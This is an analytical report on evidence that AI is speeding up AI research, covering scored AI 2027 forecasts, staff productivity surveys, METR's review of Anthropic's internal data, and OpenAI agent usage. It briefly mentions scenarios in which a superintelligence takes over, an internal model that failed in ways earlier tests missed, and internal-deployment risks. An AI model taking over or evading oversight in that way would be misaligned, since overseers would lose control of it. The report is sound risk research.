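*AI 2027* contains enough numerical predictions to be scored. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on its quantitative measures had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75%, partly because nearly half of the predictions were about compute, where growth was mostly on schedule. They later added a note that the 65% figure looked more like 75% as of July 2026.

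In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They calculated that at 75%, AI would reach the "Automated Coder" milestone in mid-2027. They define this as the point at which a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI's speed-up of research was one of the measures furthest behind, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how large that speed-up was when the story began.

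Three months later that measure was ahead of schedule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimate of the doubled pace at Anthropic to calculate that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of the scenario. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly judged it "several months ahead". He wasn't surprised, but noted that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

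The size of the lead depends on how one converts between the two measures. The scenario's multiplier covers only algorithms, while METR's figure covers overall AI progress. If algorithms normally supply half of that progress, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up implies a multiplier of about 2.4. OpenBrain passes that level around the start of 2027, since its multiplier is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January. By this cruder method, Anthropic was two or three months ahead of the scenario in October, not five. The evidence covers only one company and one measure, so it doesn't show that everything in the scenario is happening early.

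The forecasts behind the scenario have moved a long way in both directions. A correction to the timelines model in mid-2025 pushed its median date for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. As late as August he gave even odds that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. The scenario puts its arrival in August 2027. The forecasters have therefore returned to roughly their original date after abandoning it for more than a year. One new report was enough to bring them back, so their present confidence could change just as quickly.

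Progress at other companies, however, appears slower than the scenario projected. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compared the scenario with internal OpenAI and Google figures for the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can complete reliably. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's tasks were more than 110 times as long as those the two companies' systems could complete in real work. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied.

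Naam and METR could both be right. A company may speed up greatly by having AI do a huge number of fairly short tasks that people choose and put together. That would resemble OpenBrain with Agent-1 more than with Agent-3, but with a higher multiplier than Agent-1 first provided. If so, the scenario predicted acceleration too late and autonomy too early, and people would be more involved in the work at a given speed than it suggests. However, the two sets of evidence come from different companies, and messy real work is harder to compare over time than a fixed set of test tasks.

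Broader scorecards are less informative. By April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and four as behind, but the rest were still emerging or too early to test. Such counts also include easy predictions, and Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that some of theirs were already true when they published. More interestingly, the tracker found that risks were arriving before the raw capabilities expected to produce them.

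Aschenbrenner's main predictions aren't yet due. In mid-2026, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* treated both AGI by 2027 and a government AGI project as unresolved, and judged that AI revenue was behind the path he sketched. Clymer's schedule has held up worst. In it, a superintelligence has taken over by about early 2027, but in August 2026 Claude did none of Anthropic's measured research fully autonomously. Still, being somewhat early may be a smaller error than expecting progress to be too slow, as most people did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts, professional-level forecasters and the public had all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

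Some of the clearest wrong predictions in *AI 2027* concern institutions. Lifland and Kokotajlo had imagined OpenBrain's American rivals three to nine months behind, but found that the top companies were no more than two months apart. The story has China merging its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, but this didn't appear to have happened by August of that year. The authors also doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached the predicted level of security. They considered their prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error, though they suspected that the survey they had chosen measured it poorly.

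A closer race makes the committee's choice harder, because a company that stops may lose the lead to another within weeks. It also makes a vote inside one company less likely to settle the outcome. But outsiders have learned more than they do in *AI 2027*, where the public first hears of Agent-4 from a whistleblower, after the company has come to depend on it. In reality, while AI systems were still leading only a minority of the research, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and publish its conclusions, though with much of the evidence redacted.

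## What researchers forecast and what staff report about their own speed

Until METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026, outsiders who wanted to know how much AI would speed up AI research mostly had to ask forecasters and researchers what they expected, or ask employees how much faster AI had already made them. The answers bear mainly on the first premise, that AI systems doing most AI research speed up the development of their successors.

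### Forecasts made in 2025

METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute of eight people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records in general forecasting contests. The main question was how likely effective compute was to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the beginning of 2018. AI would have to improve at three times its earlier pace. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, it would have to grow a millionfold in those two years.

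The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI systems were outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected it by 2027. METR also asked them to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts surveyed thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

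The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about how an acceleration would affect the world. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took even a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects.

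Eighteen people are too few to settle much, and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The main forecast is also unresolved. A two-year period must start before 2027 to end before 2029, and METR's later estimate of a doubled pace covers only one company. The forecast of 8% was probably too low if that speed-up is compounding, but the superforecasters were right to be doubtful if it levels off at double.

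*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, and nine were academics. The interviews collected the researchers' reasons rather than probability estimates. The questions were about AI systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", a much lower bar than an automated AI researcher. Two earlier interview studies, by Epoch AI and Forethought, covered eight and five researchers respectively.

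Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same route, in which AI gets good at coding, then takes over pieces of research, then runs whole research projects. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, though many more had technical doubts about explosive growth, most often because of compute. Fifteen thought having ideas was a different ability from carrying them out, and often harder to automate. Two of the 25 instead thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

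Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvement, while academics more often expected to need a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen sceptical arguments turn out false. Academics pointed to decades of unfulfilled promises, and some interviewees noted that companies have an incentive to impress investors. People who believe in rapid progress also tend to leave universities for companies. The split could come from better information, incentives or who chooses to work where, and interviews can't separate these explanations.

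The study also touched on the second premise, about internal deployment. According to its abstract, 17 of the 25 expected advanced research systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use, but the result in the body of the paper is weaker. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. Those who expected internal use mostly mentioned competitors and scarce compute, and those who expected release mentioned the need for revenue.

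These counts describe the people interviewed, not the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, found some of them by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and recruited ten through recommendations and personal contacts. The interviews are more useful for the milestones people named in advance. One company researcher thought AI might need another five doublings to handle tasks that take a person 40 hours. Anthropic cites a METR finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, so at least three of those doublings had happened by the following spring.

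In an interview recorded in February 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that within four years AI could do everything needed to run an AI company, including making its business decisions, and a 50% chance within eight. His median guess was that progress would then be about 20 times as fast, but he saw a 25% chance that it would barely speed up, mainly because experiments might run short of compute. In the spring of 2026, his median date for AI matching people at AI research was around 2031. His earlier forecast had a median of 2033, though the two milestones aren't quite the same.

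### Fourfold, then twelvefold

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic discounted the figure, partly because many respondents might not have considered the subtleties of the question. By the autumn, the informal figure was about twelvefold.

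In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt objected to the fourfold figure because he found it unclear what Anthropic meant by productivity. On the most demanding reading, Anthropic would value keeping its AI as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times the speed without it. If he believed that, he would shorten his median forecast for the Automated Coder from four years away to about 1.3 years. He guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift was 1.55x.

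A person can truthfully report a speedup much larger than the increase in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on core work. With AI, that work takes 20 hours, and the researcher spends the other 20 on charts and tools that would have taken 200 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 240 hours without AI, which looks like a sixfold gain. But nobody would have spent 200 hours on those extras. If an hour of that handwork is worth a tenth as much as an hour of core work, the week's output is worth 60 hours of core work, and the gain is 1.5-fold. A tenth is plausible, since Kwa estimates that such barely useful code is worth 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

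Anthropic's wording was meant to exclude work of this kind, but respondents may have counted it anyway. To find out how much the distinction matters, METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers between February and April. Its questions included how long equally valuable work would have taken them without AI and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. METR's respondents reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in value, depending on the question, and 3 times in speed.

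Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged their own speed in an earlier METR experiment. The sample is also far from random, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

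The spring estimates of what it would take to double the pace of AI progress have not held up well. Anthropic wrote in April that doubling the pace would require roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, or about fortyfold if that uplift was fourfold. Greenblatt thought about fivefold would be enough. METR estimates that the pace had roughly doubled by October, when staff were reporting an uplift of twelvefold at most. If Greenblatt's conversion is right and AI caused most of the speed-up, the uplift by then was more than three times what he had guessed it to be in the spring. It may have risen that much in half a year, or his guess may have been too low.

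### A trial in which developers misjudged themselves

The experiment that made METR cautious ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

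The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and 4% for the newcomers (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase), but both intervals include zero.

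METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay (50 dollars an hour instead of 150) probably discouraged participation too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

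A reanalysis suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted, before random assignment, would go much faster with AI. Even the 12% speed-up was modest compared with what they had predicted.

METR (2026) has since tried to estimate time savings from transcripts of coding sessions. For seven of its own technical staff in January 2026, the savings on AI-assisted tasks ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, for the same reason that the researcher's sixfold week was really worth 1.5.

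### Sixteen employees and one threshold

Imprecise estimates matter more when a company bases a safety decision on them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Their estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

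The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding tools. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* pointed out that the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%, so sixteen such answers can't show that the risk is very low.

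The wording may also have steered people. Anthropic began the survey by telling employees that it was a main input on whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and in the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five people still gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no evidence of strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of these conversations, and Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards, and METR noted that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

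METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use, which had produced no credible report of the model automating a risky field of research. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%.

METR also objected that the survey was about the wrong danger, because AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could speed up progress enormously without replacing any researcher outright. The objection soon became relevant in practice, when METR reviewed the August edition in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the company's July models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

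### Correcting the polls

One could correct the polls using the error that METR measured in 2025. Developers in the first trial thought their tasks took 80% as long with AI, but the tasks took 119% as long, or about one and a half times what they believed. If Anthropic's researchers were wrong by the same ratio in March 2026, their reported fourfold gain was really about 2.7-fold, close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 from code output. One could instead add the difference of 39 percentage points. A fourfold gain means that work takes 25% as long, so adding 39 points brings it to 64%, a gain of only 1.6-fold, which is almost exactly Greenblatt's guess.

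The trial gives no reason to prefer either correction. The error may also have shrunk, since Kwa attributes part of it to inexperience with AI, and Anthropic's staff are experienced with it. Both corrections still leave a gain, so the polls are fair evidence that AI was speeding up research labour at Anthropic by the spring of 2026. But the two corrected figures imply very different effects on AI progress. Under Greenblatt's conversion, an uplift of 1.6 makes progress about 20% faster, while 2.7 makes it about 50% faster. The first premise requires AI progress to speed up, which the labour figure alone can't establish.

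Polls might measure changes in speedup better than its size. If people always exaggerate by the same ratio, a reported rise from fourfold to twelvefold is a real tripling. But similar people must answer the same question each time, and an informal figure from the autumn isn't a repeat of the March poll. Asking people to remember AI's earlier effects can't replace repeated surveys either. In 2026, METR's respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, midway through the trial that found a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but nobody can now check the recollection.

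METR suggests surveying managers, because they see what a whole team produces. It also suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month to test how much they would really pay to keep it. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who have thought hard about what uplift means than from a representative sample. He considers careful surveys one of the best sources on unreleased models. According to Lorica, METR used staff surveys and about 15 interviews in its autumn assessment, but it also had data on model performance, computing power and staffing to check the answers against.

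## Measurements of acceleration inside AI companies

Staff polls measure labour uplift, but the first premise depends on the acceleration factor, which is how many times faster AI improves than it did in a stated earlier period. A company can estimate this factor by tracking its own models' abilities over time. Outsiders usually can't, because they see a model only when the company releases it. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence so far, because METR also saw scores for unreleased models.

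### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

While preparing for a stock market listing, Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data, Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

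In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic calls this "employee-like access". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes its limits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. The dates on which models became available to most employees were among the most useful records, because they let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Using launch dates alone, a longer wait before release can look like slower progress.

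Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information. METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Full publication might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

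### How the capability index works

The benchmark part of METR's estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is a poor guide to several years of progress, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The index puts many benchmarks on one scale using item response theory, a statistical method examiners use to compare students who took different exams. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a model can get a score without taking every test.

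In a simple version of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. If *s* is 0.2, a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, one 20 points above it 98%, and one 30 points above it 99.8%. At that level the benchmark hardly distinguishes a strong model from a much stronger one, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

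Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

The scale also has no natural unit. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points in one year and 20 in the next. If the method had placed the hardest tasks half as far apart, the second year's gain would also have been 10 points, and the same task results would show no acceleration. An acceleration factor based on the index therefore depends partly on assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks.

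### How firm the doubling is

In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa points out, it excludes uncertainty from the choice of models and the assumptions about difficulty. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fit the data about equally well.

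| Estimate | Pace relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

Most of the METR team concluded, partly from unpublished evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. From the published figures alone, some acceleration looks likely, but its size is much less certain. Even if the pace has doubled on tasks with clear answers, models may not be improving twice as fast at open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to try next.

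The estimate also depends on what happened before October 2025. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow then, a return to normal would look like acceleration. One exceptional model could also have produced a temporary jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggested that the model might have used unusually large amounts of compute, in which case later models could fall back towards the old trend. METR had scores for newer, unreleased models, which made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

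The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, making its later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If tuning inflated competitors' scores in 2024 and 2025, including those scores would make the earlier trend look faster than it was, and 1.4 would be too low. Assuming the same recent pace in both calculations, tuning would have to make the earlier trend look about 36% faster to explain the whole gap.

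One could check the 1.9 figure by giving Anthropic's old and new models tasks that nobody could have tuned them for. If the old models came closer to the new ones than the index predicts, their original scores were probably too low. A gap that matched the prediction would make the figure more credible.

Anthropic's estimate from the summer was close to METR's, but its public wording made the two look further apart. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup in the private version of the report. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly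 exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97 and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Given the uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific significance, but it matters for a company policy with a threshold at two.

### AI's share of the speed-up

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80% of it. If progress runs at twice the old pace and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old pace. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, the same figure that Lifland and colleagues used to compare Anthropic with *AI 2027*. If progress instead runs at 1.3 or 3 times the old pace, the same 80% share gives a factor of about 1.2 or 2.1. The 80% is a subjective estimate that METR called substantially uncertain.

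METR was more confident about compute. It concluded from Anthropic's records that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Hiring is harder to rule out, because one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. Another researcher described how AI could have sped up the work. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they tried far more.

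METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in the late-2025 speed-up. Epoch AI found an earlier speed-up on its public index, where the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Around that time, companies turned to more reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Claude was then writing at most a few percent of Anthropic's code, so AI labour is an unlikely cause. If people can nearly double the pace by finding a better way to train models, a doubled pace is weak evidence of AI's contribution without evidence of how the work was done. The 2024 speed-up also means that METR measured the later one against a period that was already fast.

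METR's account is mainly about AI helping people, although staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training. Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The limits in the economic models could still apply, because a shortage of experiments might only become apparent once labour is much more abundant.

### Code, training speed and research judgement

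Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by the spring of 2026 Claude was writing most of the company's code, and engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as before. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For example, in April Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so they didn't save four years of research.

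Success rates are a better measure of how well Claude does the work. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. A session counted as a success if Claude clearly completed the task without correction. Another Claude model judged this, and the mix of tasks changed from month to month, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

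A fixed test avoids the second problem. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

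This result is strong evidence that Claude has become much better at a real part of AI engineering. It doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its frontier models 52 times as fast, because engineers have already worked hard to make those runs efficient. Anthropic also doesn't say how much a skilled person could speed up the code with weeks instead of hours. METR's NanoGPT agents stalled after their first easy improvements, so a large gain on one program may not be followed by more.

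The result of Anthropic's test of research judgement is much less impressive after allowing for how the company chose the cases. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time where the researcher had chosen badly, but only about 20% of the time where the researcher had chosen well. If the two samples are typical of bad and good decisions, the model's suggestion would be better about 24% of the time overall if researchers go wrong at one decision in ten, and 42% of the time if they go wrong at half.

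The selection problem doesn't affect the improvement from 51% to 64% between November 2025 and April 2026, because every model was tested on the same moments. But with 129 cases, the difference is only about two standard errors if the results are treated as independent, so Claude's judgement probably improved, but by an uncertain amount.

Anthropic says that the length of task AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. Its examples are Claude Opus 3, which managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Sonnet 3.7, which managed 90-minute tasks a year later, and Opus 4.6, which managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. Task length grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so on these three points alone growth slowed. This doesn't contradict METR's finding of a speed-up, since more than half of the second year came before that speed-up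 began. But a few data points can easily mislead, which is why METR needed many models and benchmarks to estimate a change in pace.

### Agents at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration*. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

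By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, or about 25 hours of agent runtime, for every eight-hour workday of human labour. Before June, total agent runtime had been lower than total human working time. The median researcher's agent use was worth more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th-percentile researcher's more than $7,000.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that the median had stayed around $150 a day from June into July before rising sharply. He guessed that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, much of the increase came from one new model rather than from researchers gradually learning to use agents. But spending and runtime only measure how much people use agents, so they don't show how much the agents accomplish.

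Some of OpenAI's figures are closer to research output. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help, and one support team stopped holding office hours. OpenAI cautions that its available compute also grew substantially, so agents may not account for all of the extra experiments.

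The figures also show that people were still essential. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote, much less than code, technical help or monitoring. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The pattern at Anthropic is similar.

A count of experiments can be a poor measure of frontier research. In August, for example, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments after finding preliminary signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Total activity in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed hardly changed, although much less of it involved the company's strongest model.

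OpenAI did not estimate an acceleration factor. It said the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottlenecks. Its disclosure therefore supports METR's finding that AI is doing much more of the work, but provides little evidence about whether OpenAI's models are also improving twice as fast.

### Separating AI from compute, hiring and benchmark tuning

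METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic, but companies also use compute for the experiments that lead to better training methods. A company could record that compute separately. It could also use its old and new methods to train models of the same size with the same amount of compute, then test them on the same tasks. Any difference would come from better methods or data rather than larger runs. It would not necessarily come from AI labour, since more people or experiments could have produced the better methods.

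To separate the effect of AI from the effect of hiring, a company could give randomly chosen teams a new internal model a few weeks before the others and compare their progress on similar projects. Nobody would have to work without AI, so the trial would avoid the refusals that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. But it would measure only what the newest model adds, not AI's total contribution, and a few weeks may be too short for better research to produce a better model.

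Guarding against benchmark tuning requires new tasks that the company's staff have never seen, preferably written and run by outsiders. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of public models, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Tasks with clear answers are the easiest to add, but they may exaggerate general progress. Epoch AI warned that the earlier acceleration it found might not extend to work whose correctness is hard to verify.

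Revenue is one measure that benchmark tuning can't directly inflate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the combined growth rate would have risen as Anthropic's share of the total grew, even if neither company had sped up. The same problem can affect capability trends that combine several developers, so outsiders need figures for each company as well as for the industry.

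Most of these checks require records that only the companies have. Anthropic says that good evaluators need the expertise to recognise when a test is misleading, and no stake in the company they are judging. METR met both conditions, but readers still don't have all the evidence they would need to repeat its main calculation. A second evaluator with the same access could at least check METR's judgement of AI's share, even if the records stayed confidential.

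## Internal deployment and the time left for human review

Companies rarely publish access dates like those Anthropic gave METR. The second premise is that automated researchers work inside companies before outsiders can examine them. The evidence for it comes mostly from system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models), incident reports and the few evaluators companies have let in. The third premise, that AI systems produce more research than people can review, has more evidence because a lot of AI code is public.

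### Weeks or months in private

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) collect companies' disclosures. They compare GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI with GPT-5's three weeks of safety testing by contractors, and conclude that models are now kept private for less time.

The comparison is shaky because GPT-4's six months include OpenAI's own use of the model, while GPT-5's three weeks cover only METR's access. Delaney and colleagues say in a footnote that OpenAI's staff may have had GPT-5 for longer. Still, there is no evidence in this record that OpenAI held GPT-5 back to keep a research advantage, and a company that needs revenue has good reason to sell a model soon after it works.

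The models of 2026 fit the premise better. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced it on April 7. The company's March productivity poll was therefore about an unannounced model. Even after the announcement, only a small group of cybersecurity partners got access, because Anthropic thought a general release would help attackers. OpenAI also used GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing it, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

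| Model | Internal use before release | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months | Includes safety testing |
| GPT-5 | At least three weeks | Only the outside testers' access is on record |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Six weeks before the announcement | Only selected partners had access afterwards |
| Anthropic's internal research model, 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic did not intend to release it |

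Like the older delays that Stix and colleagues cited, this record shows private use but not hoarding, since Anthropic's stated reason for restricting Mythos Preview was the model's hacking ability. But a shorter wait is not necessarily reassuring, because if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, six weeks now bring as much progress as twelve did.

Internal use can also make a model safer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited number of staff tried out a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Without this stage, customers might have encountered those failures first. But OpenAI found them only by using the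 model, so passing the earlier tests had been poor evidence that the model was safe to use internally.

### What internal models can reach

According to Delaney and colleagues, internal models and the employees who use them often have access to training infrastructure, safety tests, model weights, security controls and private code. Some staff also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. These versions have legitimate uses. For example, Anthropic used one to measure how much Mythos Preview could help people with virology protocols, which it could not have done with a model that refused to answer. But tests of the public version may be a poor guide to how a helpful-only version behaves.

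Outsiders have had little way of knowing which permissions a company grants. Delaney and colleagues quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which said that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". Companies have since disclosed more, partly because new laws require some reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

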